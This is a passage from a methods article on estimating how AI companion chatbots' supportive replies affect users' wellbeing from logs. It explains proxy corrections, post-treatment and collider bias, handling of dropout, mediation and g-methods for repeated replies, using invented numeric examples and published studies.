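Matching on the first label alone gives −2.1 points, as before. This is because, among users the first label marks as distressed, the second label also marks 85.8% of the supported users but only 63.3% of the others.

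The two rows for unsupported users show how much this matters. From one row to the other, the share with a second label of "distressed" rises by 51.4 percentage points and the share who are well falls by 19.3, so each extra point of distress on the second label goes with a 0.375-point drop in the share who are well. The supported users in the first row have 22.5 percentage points more distress on the second label than the unsupported users in the second row. If support had no effect, the share of them who are well should be 8.4 points lower. It is only 3.4 points lower, which means that support adds 5 points. The same calculation for the users labelled calm also gives 5 points, which is the true effect.

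This works only if the proxies meet demanding conditions. The first label, the proxy used for grouping, may influence the reply but must be related to later wellbeing only through distress and the reply. The second label may be related to wellbeing in other ways, but it must be related to the reply and the first label only through distress. Both labels must also contain enough information about distress. If the second label hardly varied with the first, the analyst would be dividing by a number close to zero, and small chance errors would change the result greatly.

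These conditions are harder to meet with text. Two labels drawn from the same messages will probably share errors. In the extreme case, the second label copies the first, the correction disappears, and the estimate returns to −2.1. Using two language models may not help much, because both could misread the same curt writer as calm. The second proxy also can't come from words the chatbot was responding to, since those words directly influence its reply. A survey answer the chatbot never received would be safer, as might an old conversation no longer in its memory.

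Distress can take several forms, such as loneliness, grief and fear. If each affects the reply and later wellbeing differently, two yes-or-no labels can't separate them. The analyst would need richer proxies that vary with each form, and couldn't confirm from the log that they do.

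## Handling engagement that follows the reply

Controlling for engagement after the reply is a mistake that can bias an otherwise correct estimate, even one from a randomised experiment. Analysts introduce this bias themselves, whereas unrecorded distress can bias an estimate however carefully they work. They may control for engagement because logs record it in more detail than almost anything else, and because heavy users plainly differ from light ones. Comparing someone who sent 200 messages in the week after a comforting reply with someone who sent 200 in the week after advice can therefore seem fair.

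### How controlling for later use goes wrong

Adjusting for later use removes any benefit that supportive replies produce by changing later use. Suppose a chatbot comforts a random 2,000 of 4,000 users, which raises the share still using the app a week later from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that staying raises people's chance of being well from 50% to 60%, and that the comforting reply has no other effect. Then 57% of the supported users are well (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50), compared with 55% of the others, a true benefit of 2 percentage points. But in both groups, 60% of the users who stayed and 50% of those who left are well, so an analyst who compares users with equal later use finds no effect.

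Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this overcontrol bias. They also show that controlling for a consequence of the mediator causes some of the same bias. Controlling for the number of notifications a user opened instead of time in the app, for example, would not solve the problem.

Controlling for later use can also create a false effect when neither support nor use affects wellbeing. Suppose the chatbot again comforts a random half of 4,000 users. Half of the 4,000 are isolated, and the other half are well connected to friends and family. Whatever the chatbot writes, 40% of the isolated users and 70% of the connected users will be well a week later. Comfort matters more to isolated users, so it raises their chance of staying from 50% to 90%. Connected users have a 50% chance of staying after either reply.

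| Users | Index reply | Number | Stayed | Stayed and well | Share of stayers well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Supportive | 1,000 | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Isolated | Other | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Connected | Supportive | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Connected | Other | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| All | Supportive | 2,000 | 1,400 | 710 | 50.7% |
| All | Other | 2,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 55.0% |

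Across all 4,000 users, 55% of each group are well, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. Among users who stayed, support appears to lower the share who are well by 4.3 percentage points. This is because supportive replies kept 400 more isolated users in the app, so isolated users make up 64% of the stayers who received support and 50% of those who did not.

Among the users who left, by contrast, supportive replies appear to help. Of the 600 who left after a supportive reply, 390 (65%) are well, compared with 550 of the 1,000 who left after another reply (55%), a false benefit of 10 points. An analyst who keeps everyone but controls for staying in a regression gets a mixture of the two errors, here a false benefit of 1.3 points.

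Staying is a collider in this example because both the reply and isolation affect it. The direction of the bias depends on which users support keeps. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) proves that two unrelated causes of a collider remain unrelated at a given level of it if they don't interact, meaning that each multiplies the probability of that level by the same factor whatever the value of the other. Here support multiplies the chance of staying by 1.8 for isolated users and by 1 for connected ones, so stayers who received support are no longer comparable with stayers who didn't. If support had mainly kept connected users, it would have looked beneficial.

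Cinelli and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain a well-known puzzle about smoking in pregnancy. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight. If a small baby's mother didn't smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and those causes may be more dangerous than smoking.

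### The same error in a real experiment

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) uses an experiment to show how large the distortion can be. The researchers showed 1,234 people recruited online a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court justice. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants leaned Democratic, and the added fact lowered participants' willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

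The researchers then imagined a reviewer who suspects that Eid's perceived ideology explains the effect. They adjusted for how far each participant thought Eid's politics were from their own, which they had measured after showing the biography. The estimated effect shrank to −0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The endorsement appeared to increase support for Eid by 0.26 points among people who placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point scale, and to reduce it by 0.46 points among everyone else.

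These estimates are misleading because the endorsement made Eid seem more conservative. Participants who felt close to her after reading about Trump were more conservative (4.6 on the seven-point scale) than participants who felt close to her without that information (3.7). Selecting on perceived closeness undid the randomisation, even though nobody's ideology had changed.

Montgomery and colleagues also reviewed 75 articles on experiments, published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had controlled for, or selected people by, something that the treatment could have changed. Nine of those articles showed that the treatment had changed it. Montgomery and colleagues suspect that the practice is more common in observational research, where the timing of the treatment is often less clear. They stress that the bias can be any size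 and in either direction, and that more data won't remove it.

### A test for each variable

Analysts can catch most of these errors by checking whether the index reply could have changed any variable in the analysis or who was included in it. The reply could obviously have changed a variable named "messages sent in the following week", but later engagement often enters an analysis in less obvious ways.

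| Variable or rule | Could the index reply have changed it? | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Age given at sign-up | No | Keep it |
| Messages in the two weeks before the reply | No | Keep it |
| A minimum of ten turns per conversation | Yes, if some turns follow the reply | Ten turns before the reply |
| Embedding or summary of the whole conversation | Yes | Only the text before the reply |
| Average daily use over the whole study | Yes | Average daily use up to the reply |
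| Subscription status on the day of the data export | Yes | Status when the chatbot replied |
| A survey of active users only | Yes | A survey of everyone who received an index reply |

Requiring a minimum number of turns can exclude users whom a reply drove away, because their conversations end early. The requirement usually looks like data cleaning, since very short conversations contain little to analyse. Kireyev's study of refusals measured whether the user sent another message. If Kireyev had dropped conversations with only one user message, every remaining user would have continued, and refusals would have appeared to have no effect.

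Matching on a summary of the whole conversation is also a problem because the summary may include the outcome. Suppose a comforted user writes "thanks, I feel a bit better", and the matching procedure searches for someone who received advice and had a similar conversation. It will tend to select a user who also felt better by the end, so the analyst compares two people partly because they had similar outcomes.

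Matching users on their average engagement over the whole study period makes the same error, because the average includes messages sent after the reply. Suppose the index reply comes halfway through a four-week study. One user sends 10 messages a day throughout, while another sends 6 a day before a comforting reply and 14 a day after it. Both average 10, so they appear perfectly matched, even though their earlier habits differed and the reply may have caused the later increase.

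Measuring mood from later messages also selects users by engagement, because people who stop writing have no later messages. Coppock (2019) describes the same problem in a study that emailed election officials to ask about voting rules. Officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% from senders with Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the answers were, but officials who didn't reply had no answer to compare, and the sender's name had affected who replied.

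Adjusting for a variable that comes after the reply can sometimes reduce bias. Suppose supportive replies include a prompt to turn on notifications, and users with notifications on are more likely to see the wellbeing survey. Isolated users are also more likely to see it, because they open the app more. The analyst has answers only from users who saw the survey, which is a selected group. If notifications don't affect wellbeing and share no hidden causes with it, comparing users with the same notification setting reduces the bias from this selection. Cinelli and colleagues show that this works when a post-treatment variable lies between the treatment and the selection. The method depends on knowing the causal diagram, so it doesn't justify adjusting for everything in the log.

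*The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (Rosenbaum, 1984) describes two situations in which adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable in an observational study. In one, the variable stands in for an important earlier variable that nobody recorded, as when a study of high schools has test scores from the second year but none from before students enrolled. In the other, the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment shouldn't have affected much, which suggests that they already differed before treatment. In both, Rosenbaum advises checking how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable.

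A companion log contains many variables of the first kind, because users often reveal old facts late in a conversation. Suppose that two messages after the index reply, a user mentions that her father died in March. The death came before the reply, so it could be a confounder, but the reply may have affected whether she mentioned it. If comfort encourages bereaved users to talk about their loss, then among users who mention no loss, a smaller share of those who received support will be bereaved than of those who didn't. Comparing these users will make support look better than it is. A survey question about recent losses, answered before the reply, would avoid the problem.

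Blackwell and colleagues point out that measuring people's characteristics before a treatment risks priming them, while measuring them afterwards risks post-treatment bias. A user who answers six questions about loneliness just before a supportive reply may respond differently to it. Some priming effects last for weeks, so a short gap between survey and reply may not be enough. A brief survey that the operator sends regularly to everyone seems less likely to cause priming problems than one sent just before the reply.

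### Dealing with users who leave

Matching users on engagement before the reply already accounts for recorded differences between heavy and light users, so the analyst can leave later use out of the adjustment. If the same users receive support repeatedly, use after one reply can confound the estimated effect of the next, and the analyst then needs the methods in the following section.

Leaving later use out of the adjustment doesn't help if the outcome is available only for people who stayed. The next table shows how several methods for handling the missing users perform in the example of isolated and connected users, where the true effect is zero.

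| Method | Main assumption | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only users who stayed | Support multiplies everyone's chance of staying by the same factor | −4.3 points |
| Survey all users | Everyone answers, or those who don't resemble those who do | 0 |
| Weight the stayers by isolation | The log records every shared cause of staying and wellbeing | 0 |
| Worst-case bounds | None about the missing users | −42 to +38 points |
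| Bounds for users who would stay after either reply | Support never drives anyone away | −24 to +16 points |

Surveying everyone, including people who have deleted the app, is the best solution where the operator can manage it. It means contacting people by email or text message and probably paying them to answer. A low response rate recreates the problem, because the companion's reply may also affect who is willing to answer the survey.

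Inverse probability weighting, which Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) covers, makes the users who stayed represent those who left. Each stayer gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{stay}\mid S, X)},$$

where $S$ is the kind of reply and $X$ is the user's recorded variables. In the example, a supported isolated user who stayed gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because nine in ten such users stayed. All the other stayers get a weight of 2. The 900 supported isolated stayers then count as 1,000 people and the 500 supported connected stayers also count as 1,000, so 55% of the weighted group are well, as in the other group.

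Weighting works only if the analyst knows who is isolated. If the log doesn't record this, every supported user who stayed gets the same weight and the estimate remains −4.3. Weighting also fails if some kinds of user always leave, since nobody remains to represent them. $X$ can include variables measured after the reply, such as the next day's mood score, because the analyst uses them to predict who drops out and doesn't hold them fixed when comparing wellbeing. That requires a mood score from users who later left, which is a good reason to survey people early as well as after a week.

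Worst-case bounds avoid these assumptions. The log shows that 710 of the 2,000 supported users stayed and were well, but it does not record whether the 600 who left were well. Between 35.5% and 65.5% of the supported users were therefore well, depending on how those 600 fared. For the other group, with 1,000 missing users, the range is 27.5% to 77.5%. The effect could therefore be from 35.5 − 77.5 = −42 points to 65.5 − 27.5 = +38 points. The width of this range is the sum of the two groups' shares of missing users, here 30% plus 50%. If only 5% were missing from each group, the range would be 10 points wide, which is still large compared with the likely effect of one reply.

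### Users who would have stayed anyway

Some analysts want to estimate the effect among users who would stay whichever reply they received, because these users can be compared fairly. Joffe, Small and Hsu (2007), in *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups*, explain this approach, called principal stratification, with an invented medical trial. In the trial, treating high blood pressure prevents kidney failure in some patients but does not affect heart attacks. Among patients whose kidneys fail, 30% of the treated and 24% of the untreated have a heart attack. The treatment looks harmful because the patients whose kidneys fail despite it are the sickest. The fair comparison is between treated and untreated patients whose kidneys would fail with or without treatment.

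If we assume in the companion example that support never drives anyone away, every unsupported user who stayed would also have stayed after support, so users who stay either way make up half of each group. About 1,000 of the 1,400 supported stayers would therefore have stayed anyway, while the other 400 stayed because of the support. The log doesn't show which are which. If all 400 are among the 710 stayers who are well, only 310 of the 1,000 are well. If none of them are, 710 of the 1,000 are well. Between 31% and 71% of the 1,000 are therefore well, compared with 55% of unsupported stayers, so the effect of support on users who stay either way is between −24 and +16 points.

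This range is narrower than −42 to +38, but it depends on the assumption that comfort never makes anyone leave. That may be false, since some people dislike effusive comfort and would leave because of it. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot's plea for the user to stay made people say they were more likely to quit the app. The effect also applies to a group that nobody can identify in advance, so an operator can't use it to decide which users to comfort.

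Joffe and colleagues describe a more practical alternative, grouping people by their predicted chance of an event using only information from before the treatment. An operator could estimate each user's chance of staying after each kind of reply and study those with at least a 95% chance in both cases. Few of their outcomes would be missing, and the operator could identify similar users in future. The result wouldn't apply to users who are likely to leave, whom the operator may most want to understand.

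Comparing only the users who stay can occasionally be correct. In *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms*, Piccininni and Stensrud (2026) show that this comparison is valid if the treatment affects dropout through a mechanism unrelated to every other cause of the outcome. In one of their examples, a trial of plastic surgery, the anaesthetic kills a few patients who have a rare genetic susceptibility. If that susceptibility is otherwise unrelated to their health or circumstances, the surviving patients remain comparable with the survivors in the other group.

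Something similar could happen with a software fault. Suppose that 90% of isolated users and 60% of connected users would normally stay, but that unsupportive replies crash the app on a random third of phones and those users leave. Then 60% of isolated users and 40% of connected users stay after an unsupportive reply. Isolated users make up 60% of those who stay after either kind of reply, and 52% of those who stay are well in each case. The comparison correctly shows no effect on wellbeing, even though the reply strongly affected whether users stayed.

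The crash works because it happens at random. When people stay because they value comfort, whether they stay almost certainly depends on how lonely they are, and loneliness also affects their wellbeing. An analyst should therefore assume that the stayers are not comparable unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise.

### When the direct effect is the real question

Sometimes an operator wants to know what effect comforting users would have with engagement held fixed. Suppose comfort itself raises the share of users who are well by 4 points, while heavy use lowers a user's chance of being well by 10 points. If comfort also raises the share of heavy users from 30% to 50%, the added heavy use lowers the share who are well by 2 points, so the total effect is +2 points. The total effect is the right figure for deciding whether to comfort people in the app as it stands. If the operator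 plans to impose a daily limit that prevents heavy use, the relevant figure is +4 points.

The effect under a limit is called a controlled direct effect, because it holds the mediator at the same value for everyone. Researchers who want to explain a result more often use natural effects. Hong, Yang and Qin (2021), in *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies*, define them with nested potential outcomes. If $M(1)$ is how much a user would use the app after support, $M(0)$ is how much she would use it after the alternative, and $Y(s,m)$ is her wellbeing after reply $s$ with use $m$, then

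$$\text{direct effect}=E[Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))],$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=E[Y(1,M(1))-Y(1,M(0))].$$

The two effects, +4 and −2 in the example, add up to the total effect. Both contain $Y(1,M(0))$, the wellbeing of someone who receives comfort but then uses the app as she would have after advice. Researchers cannot observe that outcome in any experiment if comfort changes how much she uses the app, so they have to infer it from other people.

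Besides a randomised reply, that inference requires a record of every common cause of later use and wellbeing, because users are not randomly assigned to heavy or light use. Isolation was such a cause in the earlier example, where the regression that controlled for staying gave a "direct effect" of +1.3 points although the true direct and indirect effects were both zero. Cinelli and colleagues note that a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome biases estimates of the direct effect but not of the total effect.

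A natural effect is even harder to estimate if the reply affects one of those common causes. For example, a comforting reply might lead a user to make peace with her partner that evening, which then affects both how long she spends in the app and how she feels a week later. If the analysis leaves out how the evening went, the relationship between use and wellbeing is confounded. Ordinary adjustment doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst sees only how the evening went after the reply the user received, not how it would have gone after the other reply.

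Hong and colleagues faced this problem in a randomised study of 694 welfare applicants with young children in California. A programme that pushed people to find work raised employment from 40% to 65%, and the researchers wanted to know how much of its effect on mothers' depression came through employment. But the programme also changed how much welfare the mothers received, which could affect both their employment and their mood. The researchers therefore treated the correlation between a mother's welfare payments with and without the programme as unknown, and recalculated the effects over a plausible range of values. The original results were sensitive to this confounding.

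An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by randomising use as well as replies. It could randomly assign users to four groups that receive either supportive or other replies, with or without a daily limit. Comparing the two groups that have a limit gives the effect of supportive replies under that limit. Users would still differ in how much of their allowance they used, but that doesn't matter when deciding whether to introduce the limit.

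### Companionship and time with other people

*Living with AI Companions* is a prominent attempt to explain companion users' lower wellbeing through a mediator. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys asked about wellbeing and three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. Only the second survey asked how much time people spent with others in person.

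The researchers found that people who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives the indirect path through in-person time. The next table shows the results in standard deviations of wellbeing per standard deviation of engagement, with the indirect paths and shares calculated from the published coefficients.

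| Engagement at the second survey | Path through in-person time | Remaining direct path (95% interval) | Share through in-person time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 28% |
| Companionship use | −0.14 × 0.15 = −0.021 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) | 30% |
| Confiding in chatbots | −0.15 × 0.15 = −0.023 | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.02) | 31% |

The abstract describes the links between engagement and wellbeing as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The coefficients don't support "mainly", since about 70% of each association remains after adjustment for in-person time. The claim seems to rest on the direct paths losing statistical significance. But for intensity of use, the association only fell from −0.08 to −0.06 after this adjustment, and the upper end of its interval moved from just below zero to just above it.

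When the researchers repeated the analysis on the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the direct paths for intensity and confiding were both −0.11 and statistically significant. In-person time accounted for only about 17% of the association for intensity in this analysis. The researchers present this as a robustness check, but people who had used chatbots more intensively a year earlier were more likely to continue, so when the analysis estimates the effect of earlier engagement, it selects people by a consequence of that engagement.

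The timing of the measurements is a more serious problem than the size of the shares. The second survey measured engagement, in-person time and wellbeing together, so the data can't show which changed first. Someone might become depressed six months after the first survey, stop seeing friends and start talking to a chatbot every evening. Her answers to the second survey would fit the researchers' explanation, even though the chatbot caused neither her isolation nor her low wellbeing.

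Adjusting for wellbeing at the first survey doesn't rule this out, because she became depressed afterwards. The adjustment is also incomplete, because earlier wellbeing is in the equation for wellbeing but not in the one for in-person time. People who were already unhappy could therefore account for some of the association between chatbot use and time alone. Without an earlier measure of in-person time, the researchers also couldn't distinguish people who had withdrawn from others during the year from people who had never had much company.

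One study measured chatbot engagement in two surveys a year apart and tried to address the timing by simulating engagement between them. The researchers mixed each person's first and second engagement scores in different proportions, added random noise and fitted the models again. The association between engagement and wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as the first score counted for more. This doesn't help to establish whether the engagement or the low wellbeing came first, because the simulated scores contain no new information about what happened during the year. If low wellbeing was increasing chatbot use, the association would also be strongest for the most recent score.

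Dropout adds a smaller uncertainty. About 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and they make up nearly all of those who didn't return. People who had been happier or had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to come back. The researchers used a Heckman correction, as Zhang and colleagues did for donated chats, but theirs has a better basis because their equation for returning includes how many earlier Prolific tasks each person had completed. That number strongly predicted returning and may have little to do with wellbeing. The sample still contains only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month when the study began, so it leaves out anyone who quickly gave up on it.

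The mediation claim is therefore not identified, so even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't confirm it. Displacement of human contact remains plausible, and the study gives good reason to look for it with more frequent surveys, as the researchers recommend. The study also concerns engagement in general, so it can't show whether supportive replies take people away from their friends or bring them closer, as a reply might by giving someone the courage to phone a friend. An operator could ask about in-person time in the same follow-up survey as wellbeing and estimate the effect of support on each. Treating human contact as a second outcome would show whether support displaces it, without the assumptions that mediation requires.

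## Estimating the effect of support repeated over weeks

Users may forget one comforting message within days. If AI companions do people lasting good or harm, it probably comes from many replies over weeks or months. The relevant comparison is therefore between sequences of replies, such as support every week and no support in any week. The difference between them is like a dose effect, except that the order of the replies may matter as well as their number.

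Sequences of replies are harder to study than single replies because users change between one reply and the next. A user who felt comforted in week one may write to the companion more often and confide more, which may lead it to comfort her more in week two. If her engagement in week one also affects her wellbeing, it mediates the effect of the first week's support and confounds the estimate of the second week's effect.

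This is called time-varying confounding, and it is familiar in medicine. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of the HIV drug zidovudine. A patient's count of CD4 immune cells influences whether doctors prescribe the drug and predicts survival, but earlier doses have already changed the count.

The rule of adjusting only for what came before the reply fails when support is repeated, because week-one engagement comes after one supportive reply and before another. Wodtke, Alaca and Zhou (2018) call this a "damned if you do and damned if you don't" dilemma in *Regression-with-Residuals Estimation of Marginal Effects*.

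### Two weeks of support

In an invented log of 10,000 users, each user has a 50% chance of receiving support from the chatbot in week one. Afterwards, 60% of the supported users and 40% of the others become heavy users. In week two, the chatbot supports 80% of heavy users and 30% of light users. Final wellbeing is 60 points, plus 2 for each week of support, minus 10 for heavy use.

| Week one | Use afterwards | Week two | Users | Average wellbeing |
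|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Heavy | Support | 2,400 | 54 |
| Support | Heavy | Other | 600 | 52 |
| Support | Light | Support | 600 | 64 |
| Support | Light | Other | 1,400 | 62 |
| Other | Heavy | Support | 1,600 | 52 |
| Other | Heavy | Other | 400 | 50 |
| Other | Light | Support | 900 | 62 |
| Other | Light | Other | 2,100 | 60 |

If the chatbot supported everyone in both weeks, 60% would become heavy users and average wellbeing would be 60 + 4 − 6 = 58. If it never supported anyone, 40% would become heavy users and the average would be 60 − 4 = 56. The true effect of always giving support, compared with never giving it, is therefore +2 points.

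An analyst who ignores heavy use compares the 3,000 users who received support in both weeks with the 2,500 who received none. Their average wellbeing scores are 56 and 58.4, so support appears to lower wellbeing by 2.4 points. This happens because the chatbot was more likely to support heavy users in week two. Heavy users make up 80% of those with two weeks of support but only 16% of those with none.

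Matching on heavy use removes that imbalance but leaves out the harm that first-week support did by turning some light users into heavy ones. The analyst compares 54 with 50 among heavy users and 64 with 60 among light users, so the estimate is +4 in both groups. In a real log, holding engagement fixed could also create a false association, as in the single-reply case.

These errors can be large. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, construct a cohort of 15,000 people in which exposure in both periods cuts the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. In the raw comparison, exposure appears to raise the risk from 39% to 51%. After ordinary adjustment for the variable between the two periods, exposure appears to have no effect, with a risk of 59% either way.

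### The g-formula

The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in the 1980s, follows events in the order in which they happened. For two weeks it is

$$E[Y(s_1,s_2)]=\sum_{l}E[Y\mid S_1=s_1,L=l,S_2=s_2]\;P(L=l\mid S_1=s_1),$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ record support in each week and $L$ is use in between.

To find average wellbeing if everyone always received support, the analyst weights the averages for heavy and light users by each group's share. Among users who received support in both weeks, heavy users average 54 and light users 64. The shares come from all 5,000 users who received support in week one, whatever they received in week two, and 60% of them became heavy users. The weighted average is 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 64 = 58. The same calculation for never receiving support uses averages of 50 and 60 and a heavy-user share of 40%, which gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56. The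 estimated effect is 58 − 56 = +2, which matches the true effect.

All three estimates use the same averages for heavy and light users and differ only in how they mix them.

| Method | Heavy users if always supported | Heavy users if never supported | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore heavy use | 80% | 16% | −2.4 |
| Hold heavy use fixed | 50% | 50% | +4 |
| G-formula | 60% | 40% | +2 |

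The g-formula also works when engagement has hidden causes, provided that they affect later support only through what the log records. In the earlier example of isolated and connected users, the true effect was zero, but comparing only those who stayed gave −4.3 points. Suppose that "stayed" now means "became a heavy user", that week-two support depends only on use, and that everyone answers the survey. After support in week one, 70% become heavy users, and 50.7% of them are well, compared with 65% of light users. The g-formula gives 0.7 × 50.7 + 0.3 × 65 = 55%. Without support, half become heavy users and 55% of both groups are well, which also gives 55%. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct, even though the log doesn't record who was isolated.

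### Marginal structural models

Weighting gives the same answer as the g-formula through a different calculation. Each user gets a weight equal to one divided by the probability of the support she received, given her history. A heavy user who received no support in either week had a 0.5 chance of receiving none in week one and a 0.2 chance in week two. The product is 0.1, so her weight is 10 and she counts as ten users.

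| Support | Use | Users | Probability | Weight | Weighted users | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weeks | Heavy | 2,400 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 6,000 | 54 |
| Both weeks | Light | 600 | 0.15 | 6.67 | 4,000 | 64 |
| Neither week | Heavy | 400 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 4,000 | 50 |
| Neither week | Light | 2,100 | 0.35 | 2.86 | 6,000 | 60 |

After weighting, heavy users make up 60% of the always-supported group and 40% of the never-supported group, the same shares as in the g-formula. The weighted averages are 58 and 56, respectively.

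A marginal structural model is an equation for average wellbeing under each possible sequence of support. Here the correct one is

$$E[Y(s_1,s_2)]=56+0\,s_1+2\,s_2.$$

First-week support has no net effect because it adds 2 points but also increases heavy use, which takes 2 points away. Supporting people only in week two would achieve the same 58 points as supporting them throughout. An operator who looked only at the total effect would miss this.

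Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that either the structural model or the weights can be wrong even if the other is right. The weights adjust for confounding, while the model describes how wellbeing depends on the sequence of support. An analyst who assumed that every week of support has the same effect would estimate 1 point per week. That gives the right difference between always and never receiving support, but it predicts 57 points for support in either single week, when the true figures are 56 for week one and 58 for week two.

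Errors in the weights can be harder to notice. In one test, Shinozaki and Suzuki estimated the probability of second-period exposure with a regression that included the right variables but left out an interaction between them. Among people not exposed in the first period, exposure in the second actually lowered the risk by 4 percentage points, but the estimate using the faulty weights was an increase of about 1 point. An operator can avoid this kind of error by rerunning the old model to measure the probability of support.

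### The assumptions behind both methods

The g-formula and the weights both require a sequential version of no unmeasured confounding. With $X$ for what the log recorded before week one, it is

$$Y(s_1,s_2)\perp S_1\mid X,\qquad Y(s_1,s_2)\perp S_2\mid X,S_1,L.$$

Users with the same recorded history must be comparable each time the chatbot chooses a reply. The earlier argument about complete inputs applies to each reply.

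Grouping replies by week can confound the estimate even if each reply was random given its own context. Suppose a user's father dies on a Tuesday and the chatbot comforts her for the rest of the week. Her weekly record shows heavy support followed by low wellbeing, but nothing recorded before that week explains either. Shorter periods reduce the problem, and treating every reply as a separate decision removes it.

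Overlap also has to hold at every step. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that has consistently responded with empathy to someone's distrust of elections. If an uncivil reply almost never follows such a history, the data can't show what effect one would have had. Similarly, a companion with a warm persona may never go a month without comforting a distressed user, in which case its log can't show how that user would fare after a month without comfort.

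### Why the weights explode

Treating each reply as a separate decision makes overlap much harder to achieve. Two decisions allow four sequences of support, six allow 64 and twenty allow more than a million. Few users, if any, will have followed a particular long sequence, and those who did may have very large weights.

Analysts usually reduce the weights by stabilising them. As UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* sets out, the stabilised weight is a product over all the time points,

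$$SW=\prod_{t=1}^{K}\frac{P(S_t\mid \text{earlier support})}{P(S_t\mid \text{earlier support and recorded history})}.$$

In the two-week example, stabilising the weights narrows their range from 2.5–10 to 0.57–2.5. This doesn't change the estimate for each sequence, but it improves precision when the structural model pools several sequences.

The weights still multiply. Suppose that before every reply, a user is equally likely to be in a heavy or a light spell of use, whatever happened earlier. The chatbot gives support with probability 0.8 in heavy spells and 0.3 in light ones. The last column of the table shows roughly how many equally weighted users would give an average as precise as 10,000 weighted ones.

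| Replies | Possible sequences | Largest stabilised weight | Effective number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 58 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,325 | 520 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11 million | 27 |

A user could receive twenty replies in one evening's conversation. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but leaves some of the confounding uncorrected.

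A structural model can reduce the number of sequences to a manageable number, for instance by assuming that wellbeing depends only on how many replies were supportive. That assumption would be wrong if support loses its value when it comes twice in a row, as in the earlier example of ten replies. It also doesn't make the weights smaller.

It may be better to estimate the effect of giving support slightly more often, with probability 0.85 in heavy spells and 0.35 in light ones, than to compare constant support with none. The weight for each reply is then its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is never far from 1. Over 20 replies, weighted data from 10,000 users would still give an estimate about as precise as unweighted data from 7,600. This policy adds only one supportive reply in every 20 replies, so its effect on wellbeing will probably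 be small, but it is closer to a change that an operator might actually make.

For future data, Fresh and Shin suggest randomising individual messages within a conversation, a design related to trials that reassign patients at several stages of treatment. If a companion gave support with probability 0.5 at every eligible moment, regardless of the user's history, all the stabilised weights would equal 1. The results would apply only to the moments the researchers chose to randomise, which could hardly include those when a user was in crisis.

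### Regression with residuals

Wodtke and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no weights. The analyst predicts each user's engagement from everything recorded earlier and keeps only the residual, which is actual engagement minus predicted engagement. In the two-week example, the predicted chance of heavy use is 0.6 after support and 0.4 otherwise. A heavy user therefore has a residual of 0.4 if she received support in week one and 0.6 if she didn't. For a light user, the residuals are −0.6 and −0.4, respectively.

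The analyst then regresses wellbeing on support in each week and on the residual, which gives

$$\hat Y=56+0\,S_1+2\,S_2-10\,(L-\hat L).$$

The coefficients for support are 0 and 2, the same as in the marginal structural model. Using heavy use in the regression instead of the residual would give 2 and 2, for a misleading total of +4. Because the residual is unrelated to first-week support, the coefficient for first-week support still includes the harm that support does through heavy use. The residual also adjusts for the confounding, because it retains the differences in use that led to more support in week two.

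Wodtke and colleagues compared regression with residuals to ordinary regression and weighting on 10,000 simulated datasets of 500 people, with two periods of treatment. Ordinary regression was badly biased throughout. Weighting worked well when confounding was mild, though its estimates were imprecise, and it became biased when the confounders strongly predicted treatment. Regression with residuals was unbiased in every scenario, as long as it allowed the effect of treatment to vary with the confounders. However, the simulated outcomes followed the same kind of linear equation that regression with residuals fits, which gave it an advantage it may not have with real users.

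They also applied it to 1,135 American children, to estimate how growing up in a poor neighbourhood affects mathematics scores. Living in a poor neighbourhood only in childhood had little detectable effect on scores in adolescence, while living in one in adolescence had a larger effect. Living in a poor neighbourhood in both periods, rather than a wealthy one, lowered scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Earlier versions of the method, which didn't allow effects to vary, gave similar results.

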